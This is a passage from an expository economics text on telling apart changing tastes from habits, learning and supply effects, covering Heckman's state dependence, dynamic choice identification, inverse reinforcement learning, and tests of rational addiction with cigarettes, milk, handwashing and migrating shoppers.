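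Foresight is the hardest evidence to interpret, because a person with changing tastes can look ahead too. In the example, the viewer loses 1 in her first month of chess, since she gives up music worth 2 for chess worth 1. She then gains 1 in every later month if she keeps watching chess. If each month counts β times as much as the one before, the gains add up to β/(1 − β), which exceeds the loss if β is above 0.5. A reasonably patient viewer with fixed tastes should therefore start watching chess at once, without any push from the app.

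Someone who foresees that her tastes will change may not start chess. If she judges the future by her present tastes, chess will always be worth 1 and music 2, so she stays with music. But if she wants to satisfy whatever tastes she will have by then, she starts chess too. A test of foresight can therefore separate the two models only if we also assume which tastes people use to judge their future.

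Economists have tested several of these restrictions on real purchases, including cigarettes. Jacobs warns that passing such a test proves less than it seems to, because behaviour can look consistent by coincidence.

### Five questions about one change

Someone who claims that a feed changed a viewer's preferences has to answer five questions, and data that answer one may not help answer the others.

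We may not know whether the viewer's exposure changed or her response to it did. We can tell from a log of everything the app showed her if it also records which chess videos were fast games and which were lectures, because we can then compare her play rates for similar videos over time.

A second uncertainty is whether watching chess changes people or some people simply like chess more than others. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, observes that people who have experienced an event are often more likely to experience it again. This pattern reflects true state dependence if the experience itself makes a person behave differently from an otherwise identical person who did not have it, and spurious state dependence if people merely differ in lasting ways that the researcher has not measured.

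Spurious state dependence can be very strong. Suppose nobody's preferences change, and half of all viewers always play 1 in 10 chess videos while the other half always play 9 in 10. A viewer who played the last chess video then has an 82% chance of playing the next, and one who skipped it has an 18% chance.

Heckman explains the possibilities with urns of red and black balls, in which drawing a red ball stands for experiencing the event. If people have urns with different mixtures that never change, their past draws help predict their future ones, but only because the draws are evidence of which urn each person has. If everyone starts with the same urn and gains a red ball after each red draw, past draws affect future ones. The contents of an urn may also drift for reasons unrelated to the draws, as when a viewer's friends take up chess. Recent draws then predict the next one better than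 old draws do, although no draw affects later ones.

Records that follow the same people over time can often separate these cases. If watching chess adds red balls, a viewer's play rate rises with her experience, whereas with a fixed urn it stays the same. In the simplest version of Heckman's test, the researcher estimates

d_it = φ_i + δ·(number of past plays) + noise

where d_it is 1 if person *i* plays the video at time *t* and 0 if she skips it, φ_i is her own baseline, and δ is the effect of each past play. If the researcher gives everyone the same baseline, δ picks up the lasting differences between people and comes out too high.

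Even unlimited records of this kind may not be enough to distinguish fixed preferences from changing ones. Suppose each viewer's urn starts with one red and one black ball and gains another ball of whichever colour she draws. After one play, her chance of playing the next video is 2/3. The chance is also 2/3 if the urns never change but the share of red balls varies across viewers, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each possible sequence of plays and skips has the same probability under both descriptions. An experiment could still tell them apart by automatically playing one chess video to a random half of new viewers. If this had the same effect as a play they had chosen, their play rate for the next video would rise from 1/2 to 2/3 with the changing urns and stay at 1/2 with the fixed ones.

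Heckman applied a more elaborate model to the yearly employment of married American women. Roughly 80% of those aged 45 to 59 either worked all the time or did not work at all. Past work made current work more likely in this group, but estimates that controlled poorly for lasting differences between the women greatly exaggerated the effect. The evidence for an effect was much weaker among women aged 30 to 44. Among the older women, the unmeasured influences had a correlation of about 0.92 from one year to the next and 0.85 over two years, which resembles the drifting urn more than the fixed one.

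Heckman's definition of true state dependence includes changes in preferences, prices and constraints. Working might have given the women skills that raised their wages, or it might have made them like working more. Heckman thinks human capital explains part of the result but accepts that other explanations fit it too. A randomised experiment that proved a feed had changed its viewers would likewise not show whether their preferences had changed.

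The third question is whether the recommender system has improved or the viewer has changed. A company could test this by keeping a copy of last month's system and using it to choose some of her videos today from the same pool the new system uses. If she plays 1 in 10 of the old system's chess videos, as she did before, and 5 in 10 of the new system's, the system has become better at picking chess videos she likes. If she plays 5 in 10 of both, she has changed. The comparison is fair only if she has not already seen the best of the old system's choices.

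A change in beliefs can also look like a change in what someone values. A viewer might at first expect one in four chess videos to be good and value a good one at 4, which makes a chess video worth 1 to her. If its value rises to 3, she may now expect three in four to be good, or she may now value a good one at 12. Her choices between chess and music fit either explanation. Asking her how many good videos she expects would help distinguish the two, provided she answers honestly and means the same thing by "good" both times.

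The remaining question is whether a stock of consumption capital grew inside a fixed utility function or the function itself changed. For the other questions, we can play a random viewer an extra video, bring back an old recommender system or correct a mistaken belief, and the rival answers predict different results. But if neither side restricts its model, no intervention can distinguish these two answers by its effect on choices, because the intervention becomes part of the history h and U(x, h) = u_h(x) still holds. Someone who thinks that preferences are mental states can still hope for evidence other than choices. If both sides commit to restrictions, such as a skill that fades by a stated amount and a taste that does not fade, choosing between the two models is an ordinary empirical question.

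### What choices leave open in dynamic models

The equivalence proof allows tastes to depend on the past in any way. But even if everyone agrees that tastes are fixed, many different tastes can fit the same choices. Economists use dynamic discrete choice models to study decisions such as when to retire. In these models, a person picks one of a few options in each period and considers how her choice will affect her later. Rust (1994) proved in *Structural estimation of Markov decision processes* that choices alone do not reveal the utility function in these models.

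Rust (2014), in *The Limits of Inference with Theory*, stresses how strong the assumptions behind this result are. The model assumes that people maximise expected utility, that their utilities add up over time, and that influences the economist cannot see affect their situation only in limited ways. It also assumes that people have correct beliefs about how their situation will develop, so it cannot represent a viewer who misjudged chess videos. Even under these assumptions, every discount factor between 0 and 1 fits the choices, and so do many utility functions that are not just rescaled versions of one another.

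Magnac and Thesmar (2002) showed in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* that, to infer utilities from choices, an economist has to supply the discount factor, the distribution of the random influences on choice, and the present and future utilities of one reference option. Exactly one set of utilities for the other options then fits the data.

A version of the chess example with two months shows how this works. Let music be the reference option, with a utility of 0 in both months. A viewer without skill plays the chess video 1 time in 10 in either month, and one who spent the first month on chess plays it 5 times in 10 in the second. In the commonly used logit model, the logarithm of the odds of choosing chess equals the difference in value between chess and music. In the second month, when there is no future to consider, chess is therefore worth log(0.1/0.9) = −2.20 without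 skill and log(0.5/0.5) = 0 with it. In this model, skill raises the value of having the choice next month by log 2 − log(10/9) = 0.59. If u is what chess is worth to the viewer in the first month, apart from its effect on the second, then

u + 0.59β = −2.20

Her choices imply that u is −2.20 if she ignores the future (β = 0) and −2.73 if β is 0.9. A viewer who finds chess rather dull and ignores the future therefore makes the same choices as one who finds it duller but values the skill.

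The assumption that the utility of music is fixed also matters. The play rate of 5 in 10 shows only that chess and music are equally attractive to a skilled viewer. The utility of chess may have risen from −2.20 to 0, or the utility of music may have fallen from 0 to −2.20 while chess stayed at −2.20. In the second case, watching chess makes the following month worse, and with β at 0.9 the first month's u has to be −0.75 instead of −2.73. So the same play rates fit both a viewer who came to enjoy chess and one who came to enjoy music less, but only the first is better off because of the month of exposure.

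Magnac and Thesmar show that the problem remains even under the common assumptions that the economist knows the date of the last decision or that one option ends the process for good. Hidden differences between people make it worse. If there are two types of viewer and the economist cannot tell them apart, the behaviour of one type can be almost anything within certain limits.

An exclusion restriction, which assumes that something affects the future without affecting the present, can be more useful. In the example with music at 0, suppose the app announces that every chess video will be worth 1 more next month. An unskilled viewer who ignores the future still plays chess 10% of the time this month, but the rate rises to about 14% for an unskilled viewer with β at 0.9. Magnac and Thesmar prove that such a restriction can determine the discount factor if we know the distribution of the random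 influences and a technical condition holds. Abbring (2020) finds that, contrary to what many economists had thought, an exclusion restriction does not in general narrow the discount factor to a single value. The restriction still rules out some patterns of choice, so data can contradict it.

An economist may not need to know the utilities to make a particular prediction. For example, if only tonight's chess video becomes more enjoyable, and by a known amount, the patient and the impatient viewer respond in the same way. In *Identification of Counterfactuals in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Souza-Rodrigues studies when data can determine such predictions even though several utility functions fit the observed choices.

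Experiments also help, because they eliminate models that predict the wrong response, but Rust doubts that they can always identify a single model. If infinitely many models fitted the original data, more than one might survive even an endless series of experiments. Rust adds that economists who give up the assumption of rational choice should expect more of this trouble, because they have a larger class of theories to choose from. The same applies to economists who let tastes change.

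### Wants and the ability to pursue them

Every model in the previous section assumes that people do what is best by their own preferences, apart from some random variation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what we can infer without this assumption. They study inverse reinforcement learning, in which a computer program is used to infer what people want from what they do. They describe a person by a reward function, R, which states what she wants, and a planner, p, which turns any reward function into behaviour and includes all her biases. They assume the observer knows her behaviour, π, in every possible situation.

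Even so, for every reward function R there is a planner p such that p(R) = π, because one possible planner produces π whatever the person wants. The chess viewer's behaviour therefore fits someone who wants to do exactly what she does and succeeds, someone who wants nothing and acts by rote, or someone who wants the opposite and always makes the worst possible choice. Watching her in more situations does not help, because a planner can cover those too. Armstrong and Mindermann add that whatever an assistant does on her behalf, some reward function that fits her behaviour makes the result at least half as bad as the worst possible.

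Preferring the simplest explanation may not lead to the sensible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function together. Any pair that fits has to contain enough information to generate the behaviour, and the three absurd pairs contain hardly anything else, so they are among the simplest. A sensible pair also has to state how strong each bias is and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture that the sensible pair is probably more complex.

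The conjecture can be challenged, because the shortest description of human behaviour may be one that states what people want and how they pursue it. The sensible pair would then be about as simple as the absurd ones. But another of their results does not depend on the conjecture. If we reverse the sign of the reward function and make the planner seek the lowest reward instead of the highest, the behaviour is the same and the description is hardly any longer. We therefore cannot use simplicity to determine whether the viewer wants chess or wants to avoid it.

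*Nearly-Optimal Dynamic Programming and Behavioral Rules* (Stahl, 2015) shows that any rule of behaviour is a nearly optimal solution to some decision problem. So if we can choose the problem freely, the claim that people behave nearly optimally rules out no behaviour.

Adding a planner to the model allows another explanation of the viewer's new habit. Music may have been worth 2 to her and chess 1 all along, but after a month of videos that start by themselves, she watches whatever comes first, which adds 2 to the pull of the chess video. She then chooses chess by 3 to 2, as she did when her skill grew or her tastes changed, but here only her ability to act on what she wants has changed.

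People judge each other's wants and weaknesses every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People cannot have learned these from observed behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann describe one early attempt to build such assumptions into a program. The program starts from a nearly rational planner and adjusts it to fit the behaviour of someone with systematic biases. Another approach is to learn a person's planner from tasks in which we already know what she wants. For instance, we could pay the viewer to find music videos and see how often chess distracts her, if we assume that she is equally distractible when she watches for pleasure.

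### Models that can turn out to be wrong

Rust argues that models of dynamic choice are not meaningless just because fixed and changing tastes can fit the same choices. Models are simplified approximations, and they become interesting when economists restrict them enough for data to reject them. A theory flexible enough to fit any choice explains nothing. James Heckman and Salvador Navarro complained in 2007 that results about dynamic choice had encouraged the belief that the findings of such models depend on the investigator's whim. If that were so, the choice between fixed and changing tastes would be only a convention.

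Rust gives an example of an analysis that was possible only because the researchers limited the decision rules they considered. In a laboratory experiment by El-Gamal and Grether, people guessed which of two bingo cages a sample of balls had come from. The researchers estimated how many people followed each rule in a limited class. The largest group used Bayes' rule, the correct way to combine the sample with the prior odds, and the next largest chose the cage that looked most like the sample.

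Restricted models have also predicted what happened when circumstances changed. Todd and Wolpin estimated a model of schooling and fertility using data on Mexican families who had not received a school subsidy, and it forecast reasonably well how the subsidy affected families who did receive it. Misra and Nair modelled the sales staff of a contact lens company and found that the best salespeople worked less hard once they reached a ceiling on their commission. The company adopted a new pay plan based on the model, and revenue rose by 9%, or about $12 million a year. Rust considers this the most convincing practical success of such models but admits that few others are as clear.

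These successes are evidence that something in the models stayed the same when the policy changed, which is what economists in this tradition mean by calling a model "structural". Rust doubts that preferences always stay the same in this sense. Only 69% of the American families entitled to one welfare benefit claimed it, and economists explain such figures by adding a term for the stigma of claiming. A government can increase that stigma with a media campaign, so a model that treats the stigma as fixed will make bad forecasts of a policy that includes one. An economist could make the campaign an input to a fixed utility function, but would still have to predict the size of its effect.

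A fixed-taste model of the chess viewer could also make a prediction that might turn out false. Suppose U(chess, S) = 1 + 2S, where S is her skill. Then a chess course that raises S to 1 should lead her to choose chess videos even if she has never seen one in her feed. If people come to like chess through repeated exposure instead, the course should make no difference and she should keep choosing music. The two models give different causes for the change, so an experiment could show that one of them is wrong. Its defenders could then revise it to fit the result, but they would have to accept the other model's account of the cause.

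## Economic tests: prices, foresight and migration

Most tests of rational addiction use cigarettes, whose price changes whenever a government raises the tax on them. *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction* (Becker, Grossman and Murphy, 1994) became the model for later tests. It used cigarette sales and prices in the American states from 1955 to 1985 to test whether people smoke less this year if cigarettes will cost more next year, as rational addicts would but myopic ones would not.

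### The cigarette equation

Suppose that habit capital lasts exactly one year, so that a smoker's stock this year is whatever she smoked last year. One more cigarette gives her some utility now and changes what she will get next year. With the quadratic utility function from the theory of rational addiction, and with next year counting β times as much as this year, she smokes up to the point where

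a_c + a_cc·c_t + a_cS·c_{t−1} − μp_t + β(a_S + a_SS·c_t + a_cS·c_{t+1}) = 0

Solving for this year's consumption gives the equation that economists estimate:

c_t = θ·c_{t−1} + βθ·c_{t+1} − γ·p_t + constant, where θ = a_cS/(−a_cc − β·a_SS)

The equation includes next year's consumption because smoking now makes next year's cigarettes more enjoyable at the margin, which matters more to someone who will smoke a lot of them. A positive θ means that past smoking raises present smoking. A positive coefficient on next year's consumption means that the smoker looks ahead, and dividing it by θ gives β. For example, if θ is 0.4 and the coefficient on next year's consumption is 0.36, then β is 0.9, so the smoker values next year's utility at 90% of this year's.

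Estimating the equation directly would be misleading. If a long recession makes people in one state smoke more for several years, their past, present and future smoking will all be high, even if smoking isn't habit-forming. Becker and colleagues therefore used only the part of past and future consumption that past and future prices could predict. They found that lower past prices and lower future prices were both associated with more smoking in the present. The long-run response to price was almost twice the short-run response, so a higher tax raises much less extra revenue in the long run than at first.

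In *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking* (1991), Frank Chaloupka tested the theory's further prediction that a price change has a larger long-run effect on people who are more addicted or more impatient. He found both patterns among smokers. In the worked example of the last chapter on addiction theory, raising the discount rate σ from 0.5 to 1.5 doubles the long-run response.

Even at face value, these results reject only myopia, because a smoker who foresees changes in her own tastes can follow the same equation.

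### Addicted to milk

Auld and Grootendorst (2004), in *An empirical analysis of milk addiction*, applied the same test to Canadian data on milk, eggs and oranges. All three looked rationally addictive, and milk looked more addictive than cigarettes.

A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose that nobody has a milk habit, but that demand for milk drifts. Each year its distance from the average is 0.9 times last year's distance, plus a random shock. The best prediction of this year's demand from the years on either side is then

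0.9/(1 + 0.9²) × (last year + next year) = 0.497 × (last year + next year)

These numbers arise only because milk consumption is similar from one year to the next. A researcher who read them as θ and βθ would wrongly conclude that milk drinkers are addicted and value next year as much as this one.

Using prices to predict past and future consumption is meant to remove this problem, but it often failed to do so in Auld and Grootendorst's simulations. False evidence of addiction was likely if consumption was strongly correlated from year to year, or if even a small part of the variation in prices was a response to demand. Some common statistical choices, such as using more instruments than the equation needs, had the same effect.

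Another difficulty lies in the equation itself. With θ at 0.4, β at 0.9 and a constant price, every path of the form

c_t = c* + A·0.48^t + K·2.29^t

satisfies it, where c* is the steady level. Only the paths with K = 0 are sensible plans, since the last term otherwise grows without limit. If K is just 0.01 packs, consumption is already 40 packs away from the sensible path after ten years. Laporte, Dass and Ferguson (2017), in *Is the Rational Addiction model inherently impossible to estimate?*, used simulations to argue that this feature may explain why researchers so often find odd discount rates.

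Dragone and Raggi (2021), in *Resolving the milk addiction paradox*, propose estimating the sensible path instead:

c_t = λ·c_{t−1} + φ₁·p_{t−1} + φ₂·p_t + φ₃·p_{t+1} + constant

Future consumption has dropped out, and the test of foresight is whether φ₃, the effect of next year's price, differs from zero. They simulated 2,000 consumers, each with 1,000 alternative histories of 500 periods. Their equation found no foresight in consumers who had none, and found it in those who did. It still did so when they added up the consumption of 100 people at a time. They then returned to Auld and Grootendorst's Canadian data:

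| Good | Effect of last year's consumption | Effect of this year's price | Effect of next year's price | Standard error of the last figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | 0.879 | −0.093 | −0.140 | 0.015 |
| Milk | 0.772 | −0.478 | 0.285 | 0.169 |
| Eggs | 0.832 | −0.087 | 0.021 | 0.050 |
| Oranges | 0.751 | −0.634 | 0.136 | 0.120 |

Only cigarettes are rationally addictive by Dragone and Raggi's criterion. The result for cigarettes is clear, but the result for milk is less certain. The estimated effect of next year's milk price is twice the size of the effect for cigarettes, and it is statistically insignificant only because it is so imprecise. Dragone and Raggi also accept a positive effect as a sign of foresight, because people may stock up before a price rise. With a slightly smaller standard error, milk would therefore have counted as addictive again. The Canadian series have only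 one observation a year, starting in the 1960s, which is far fewer than 500.

The milk paradox is evidence against the assumption that the statistical method can separate habits from drifting demand. It doesn't show whether smokers look ahead or whether their tastes are stable.

### Taxes announced in advance

The cigarette studies also assumed that smokers knew next year's price. Gruber and Köszegi, in *Is Addiction “Rational”?*, checked this against the legislative record and found that states had enacted only 8 of 160 cigarette tax increases between 1973 and 1996 at least a year before they took effect. They also suspected that slow trends explained the apparent foresight. If attitudes turn against smoking in a state while its legislature keeps raising the tax, low smoking this year will go with a high tax next year even if no smoker thinks ahead. When they repeated the original analysis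 with data up to 1997 and allowed each state its own trend, higher taxes next year instead went with more smoking this year.

Their own test uses the months between the passing of a tax increase and the day it takes effect. For sixty-eight of the increases, this gap was one to seven months. During the gap the price hasn't changed, but anyone who follows the news knows that it will.

Gruber and Köszegi could not use cigarette sales to measure smoking before an announced tax increase, because people stock up. In November 1988, California passed an increase from 10 to 35 cents a pack, to start in January. Sales jumped from 6.68 packs a head in November to 8.71 in December, then fell to around 6. Gruber and Köszegi instead measured smoking by month and state using birth records, which from 1989 included how much each new mother smoked. This gave them about 4 million observations a year.

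Among these women, an announced price rise of 10% reduced smoking by about 1.8% before it took effect, or by about 1.5% after allowing for state trends. The drop was not due to shops raising their prices early. In Alaska, for example, which passed a 70-cent tax increase in May 1997 to start in October, the price rose by 4 cents in the third quarter and by 88 cents in the fourth.

This is much better evidence against myopia than the annual data, at least for new mothers, who may not be typical smokers. But the effect is surprisingly large. Gruber and Köszegi estimate that about half of the total fall in smoking came before the tax took effect. In the worked example of a smoker who hears about a price rise a year ahead, only about a tenth of the eventual fall comes before the rise. Pregnant women may have been deciding whether to quit altogether, and a coming tax is a good reason to quit now.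 Some may also have become less willing to admit to smoking when the tax was in the news. Gruber and Köszegi looked for an anti-smoking campaign in Boston newspapers before two Massachusetts tax increases and found none, but they accept that they cannot rule out this explanation.

### Planning to quit tomorrow

Becker and Murphy's addict looks ahead, and she also sticks to her plans. Gruber and Köszegi keep the foresight and drop the consistency. Their smoker values her life from today onwards as

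U_t + b·(βU_{t+1} + β²U_{t+2} + …)

where b is less than 1. She discounts the whole future relative to today, so her patience depends on how near the choice is.

Suppose b is 0.6, β is so close to 1 that we can ignore it, and a cigarette gives a smoker 10 units of pleasure at once and does 14 units of harm later. Tonight's cigarette is worth 10 − 0.6 × 14 = 1.6, so she smokes it. Tomorrow's is worth 0.6 × (10 − 14) = −2.4, so she plans to do without it. Tomorrow night she repeats the calculation and smokes again. If she is naive, she believes each time that she will stop the next day. If she is sophisticated, she knows that she won't, and she may look for a way to restrict her future choices.

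News of a future tax also affects this smoker, because she still gives some weight to the future. Gruber and Köszegi found her behaviour too similar to the rational addict's for their data to distinguish the two. Piccoli and Tiezzi (2021), in *Rational addiction and time-consistency*, likewise object that the standard equation cannot separate a person's short-run discount factor from her long-run one.

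The evidence for inconsistency therefore has to come from elsewhere. In one study that Gruber and Köszegi describe, smokers tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette above a daily limit. They had a reason to do this only if their present and future preferences conflicted. Of American high-school seniors who smoked, 56% said that they would not be smoking in five years, but only 31% of that group had stopped five years later. Among those who smoked more than a pack a day, 74% of those who had expected to quit were still smoking five years later, compared with 72% of those who had not. Failed attempts to quit are weaker evidence, since Becker and Murphy's theory allows for them. Gruber and Köszegi reply that smokers try to quit every eight and a half months on average, which seems too often to be explained by smokers still learning how hard it is.

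The rational and time-inconsistent models of addiction imply very different cigarette taxes. Using standard values of a life, Gruber and Köszegi estimate that smokers do themselves about $30 of harm per pack, roughly 100 times the harm they do to others. A rational addict already takes the harm to himself fully into account, but a time-inconsistent addict gives it too little weight. Even if the inconsistency is modest, Gruber and Köszegi's simulations support a tax at least a dollar a pack higher than the rational model does.

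It isn't obvious whether the inconsistent smoker's preferences change. The formula, including b, is the same every day. But on Monday she would rather not smoke on Tuesday, and when Tuesday comes she would rather smoke, although she has learned nothing and her stock may be no larger. If we describe outcomes by their dates, her ranking of the same two outcomes has reversed. Stable tastes in Stigler and Becker's sense would rule out this reversal, so the torn dollar bills are more direct evidence against stable tastes than any of the price data.

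### Handwashing in West Bengal

An experimenter can announce a future change to some people and not to others, which removes most of the problems with tax data. Hussam, Rabbani and colleagues (2017), in *Habit Formation and Rational Addiction*, did this with a good habit, washing hands with soap before dinner. They studied 2,943 households in 105 villages in West Bengal. Almost every household had soap, but only 14% reported using it before eating. Asked why, 57% said without prompting that they did not have the habit.

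In their model, a household's habit stock is k_t = γ·k_{t−1} + w_{t−1}, where w is 1 on days it washes and 0 otherwise. A household that considers only today washes if σ·k_t exceeds the cost of washing. Suppose γ is 0.5, σ is 1 and the cost is 1.6. A household with no habit does not wash. If a reward gets it to wash three days in a row, its stock rises to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and it keeps washing without the reward. A household that understands this and expects a reward next month has a reason to start now, because washing will be easier by then.

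The researchers gave some households a soap dispenser with a hidden sensor that recorded the time of every press. In some villages, a lottery decided which households would also be monitored, with a surveyor reading the sensor and reporting back every two weeks. Some winners first heard about the monitoring on the day it began, about two months after they got the dispenser. Others heard well in advance, and the surveyor circled the starting date on their calendar. In other villages, households earned a ticket for each day they washed their hands at dinnertime. They could exchange the tickets for household goods, and some households learned in advance that the reward would triple.

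Households that expected monitoring washed more before it began than households that expected nothing, by 5.2 percentage points over the whole wait and by 8 points, or 39%, in the last three weeks. Households that expected triple tickets did not wash any more than the rest. Hussam and colleagues explain this by the weak effect of the triple tickets themselves, which gave households little reason to prepare for them. The tickets raised washing by 2 points on average, or 5 points once people had the extra tickets in hand, while monitoring raised it by 7 to 8 points. This explanation is reasonable, but it leaves only one of the two announcements as evidence for foresight. The published article, *Rational Habit Formation* (Hussam, Rabbani and colleagues, 2022), bases the same conclusion on the response to future monitoring.

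As with the cigarette taxes, the response to the announcement is suspiciously large, about the same size as the response to monitoring itself. Households may have felt watched as soon as they heard about monitoring. Hussam and colleagues point out that washing rose in every group on the days surveyors visited, when everyone was thinking about soap, and that it rose further among those expecting monitoring. But on those visits the surveyors reminded only the households expecting monitoring of its start date, and that reminder could have caused the extra rise. The test would be more convincing if the surveyors had given the other households an equally pointed reminder of an irrelevant date. Economists have since used advance announcements to test foresight in phone use.

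The effects outlasted the rewards, which suggests that households had built up a habit or knowledge. In the first month after monitoring ended, households that had been monitored still washed 9.6 points more than those with only a dispenser. Hussam and colleagues argue that this was habit rather than learning, because households whose children's health improved most were no more likely than others to keep washing.

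The later data are harder to fit to a simple stock. According to the American Economic Association's *Making healthy practices habitual* (2022), households that earned tickets washed 62% of the time, against 36% for those with only a dispenser. Some months after the tickets stopped, the difference had disappeared. It returned the next winter, when the households that had earned tickets washed nearly twice as much as the others. A single stock that fades steadily should not recover by itself. Perhaps the habit was tied to winter, when households had formed it, or perhaps people had learned that soap matters most when coughs and colds are going round. The experiment rejects complete myopia, subject to the doubt about reminders, and it counts against the simplest law of motion for the stock. It did not test whether these households had acquired a habit or had come to want clean hands.

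### Shoppers who moved

Habit stocks may last far longer than a few months. Bronnenberg, Dubé and Gentzkow (2012), in *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, studied Americans who had moved between states. They combined purchase records from about 38,000 households, covering 238 categories of packaged goods, with a survey of where household members had lived.

A leading brand of coffee or mayonnaise often sells much better in one region than in another. This could be because shops in the first region stock and promote it more, or because people who grew up with it prefer it. We can separate these explanations by studying shoppers who move between regions, because the shops, prices and advertisements around them change immediately while their past stays the same.

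About 60% of the difference in brand purchases between the old state and the new one disappeared immediately. The rest closed slowly. Half of it remained after more than 20 years, and some was still detectable after 50. Suppose a brand has 30% of sales in one state and 70% in another. A shopper who moves from the first to the second soon buys it about 54% of the time. Twenty years later she still buys it no more than about 62% of the time, compared with 70% for lifelong residents.

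More than half of what looked like regional taste was a difference in supply, just as a change in what a feed shows can look like a change in the viewer's tastes. Present conditions alone cannot explain the remaining 40%. One assumption behind this split between supply and the past is that, before they moved, movers bought much the same brands as their neighbours who stayed. If they didn't, the split would be different.

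The study describes the lasting part as a stock of capital built up by past purchases and exposure, in the spirit of Becker and Murphy. This is an odd sort of capital, because a trained ear makes music more rewarding but nobody needs skill to enjoy one brand of mayonnaise over another. Ignorance is not a very good explanation either, since a shopper has had 20 years to try the other brand for a few dollars, though she may never bother. The remaining explanations are habit, a fondness for the familiar and a difference in taste, and it is hard to say how these would differ for a choice between two jars on the same shelf. The study doesn't test foresight, and it shows that past purchases and exposure affect choices long afterward without showing what they change.

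### Tests without a formula

All of these studies assume something about the shape of the utility function, and a bad assumption can make stable tastes look unstable. Revealed-preference tests avoid this by checking whether any utility function could fit a person's purchases.

Suppose a household buys only tobacco and food:

| | Price of tobacco | Price of food | Tobacco bought | Food bought | Total spent |
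|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $1 | $2 | 2 | 4 | $10 |
| Year 2 | $2 | $1 | 4 | 2 | $10 |

In year 1 the household spent $10 on its basket, though it could have bought the year 2 basket for $8. In year 2 it could have bought the year 1 basket for $8, but it chose the year 2 basket. If the household always prefers more to less, no fixed ranking of the two baskets fits both choices.

A habit could explain this, because the household that chose in year 2 had smoked the year before. Crawford (2010), in *Habits Revealed*, works out what a habit model implies without assuming a formula. If the effect of smoking lasts one period, a household with a consistent plan buys tobacco up to the point where

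r_t = r⁰_t + r¹_{t+1}

Here r_t is the price of tobacco, discounted to the start of the plan. The household would pay r⁰_t for what another unit adds now, and r¹_{t+1} is the value of that unit's after-effect next period, which is negative for a harmful habit. We cannot observe how the price divides into these two parts. The household fails Crawford's test if no way of dividing the price, period by period, makes its purchases consistent with one fixed utility function of current goods and last period's tobacco.

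Crawford applied this to a Spanish panel that recorded the same households' purchases quarter after quarter. A model with habits must fit at least as many households as a model without, because it allows r¹ to be zero throughout. The number of extra households it fits should therefore be compared with the number of sets of random purchases it would also fit. A household with stable tastes can still fail the test, because it may have misjudged future prices, been unable to borrow, or have a habit that lasts more than one quarter. Adding more lags lets the model fit more households but makes a pass less informative.

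Adams, Blundell, Browning and Crawford (2015), in *Prices versus preferences*, start from the other side. They let tastes change and calculate the smallest change that would make the purchases consistent. Utility in year *t* is

v(x, z) + α_t·x

where x is tobacco, z is everything else and v never changes. A taste change is a change in α_t, the extra utility from each unit of tobacco. We can express it in money as a change in what the household would pay for one more unit. In the example, if we take year 1 as the baseline, that amount must have risen by more than $1 by year 2. At a tobacco price of $2 less this amount, the year 1 basket is no longer the cheaper one, and the contradiction disappears.

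A study applied the method to British household spending data to examine how far prices and tastes had each driven changes in tobacco use. Prices alone could not explain these changes. Tastes shifted further away from tobacco among more educated people than among less educated people.

"Taste change" here means whatever moved demand for tobacco apart from prices and total spending. It could include news about lung cancer, which would be a change in beliefs. A habit stock could also account for it. In the theory of rational addiction, the term a_cS·c·S adds a_cS·S to the utility of each extra cigarette, just as α_t does. And if α_t can take any value each year, the model can fit any purchases by a household that never buys the same amount of tobacco twice. We can choose a v with sharply diminishing returns to tobacco, then set α_t each year so that the best amount is what the household bought.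 Finding some shifts was therefore nearly guaranteed, so the interesting result is how large they had to be and who made them.

But an ordinary habit stock cannot move as freely as α_t. It should be high after years of heavy smoking and fall only after people cut down. If tobacco became less appealing to people who were still smoking as much as before, an ordinary habit could not be the cause, though a health warning could. Checking this requires each person's smoking history, which the British survey lacks because it interviewed different households every year.

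## Learning what one likes versus coming to like it

A health warning may change what a smoker believes about cigarettes without changing how much she values pleasure or health. People also revise their beliefs by trying things. Economists call a product an experience good if people learn its value mainly by consuming it, an idea they usually trace to Phillip Nelson's 1970 work. A film is an experience good because a viewer can't tell from the poster how much she will enjoy it, whereas she can measure a table before buying it.

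Suppose the chess viewer expects chess videos to give her 2 units of enjoyment on average, and that she is as sure of this as if she had already watched four of them. She then watches four that average 4. If she follows Bayes' rule, her new estimate is

(4 × 2 + 4 × 4)/8 = 3

If music videos are worth 2.5 to her, she now switches from music to chess. She would have enjoyed the same chess videos just as much before, so her taste is the same and only her probabilities, in Bradley's terms, have changed.

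### Signs of learning

The clearest sign of learning is surprise. Compare two viewers whom the app persuades to watch chess for a month:

| | Expected at first | Enjoyed at first | Expected after a month | Enjoyed after a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewer who learns | 2 | 4 | About 4 | 4 |
| Viewer who changes | 2 | 2 | About 4 | 4 |

Both viewers would choose music at the start and chess at the end. But the learner enjoys her first chess videos twice as much as she expected, while the other viewer forecasts correctly and comes to enjoy chess only later. To tell them apart, a researcher has to ask each viewer to forecast her enjoyment before each video and rate it afterwards, starting with the first. The comparison fails if a rating of 4 comes to mean something different to the viewer over the month, or if her expectations affect how much she enjoys a video. The comparison also can't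 show whether the viewer who changed had gained skill or had come to want different things.

The effect of learning should also shrink with experience. The learner's first four videos raise her estimate by 1, the next four by 0.33 and the four after that by 0.17. Someone who already knows that chess is worth 4 to her should not respond to more exposure. But habits can follow the same pattern. In the handwashing model, each extra day adds less to the habit than the one before, so a long-established habit grows little. A break in exposure might help distinguish the two, since a habit should fade while a viewer may remember for years that she likes chess. But people forget, and the brand preferences of shoppers who moved between states took decades to fade.

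Researchers can also give people the information without the exposure. This works best for qualities that everyone judges alike. *Beyond the Stars* (Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto, 2025) reports a large online experiment in which ratings helped consumers when they agreed on which product was better, but not when their tastes differed. Filtered ratings and algorithmic recommendations did help consumers with different tastes. So if a good review makes a viewer watch as much chess as a month of exposure would, she probably lacked information, but a review that has no effect may have contained no information about her own taste.

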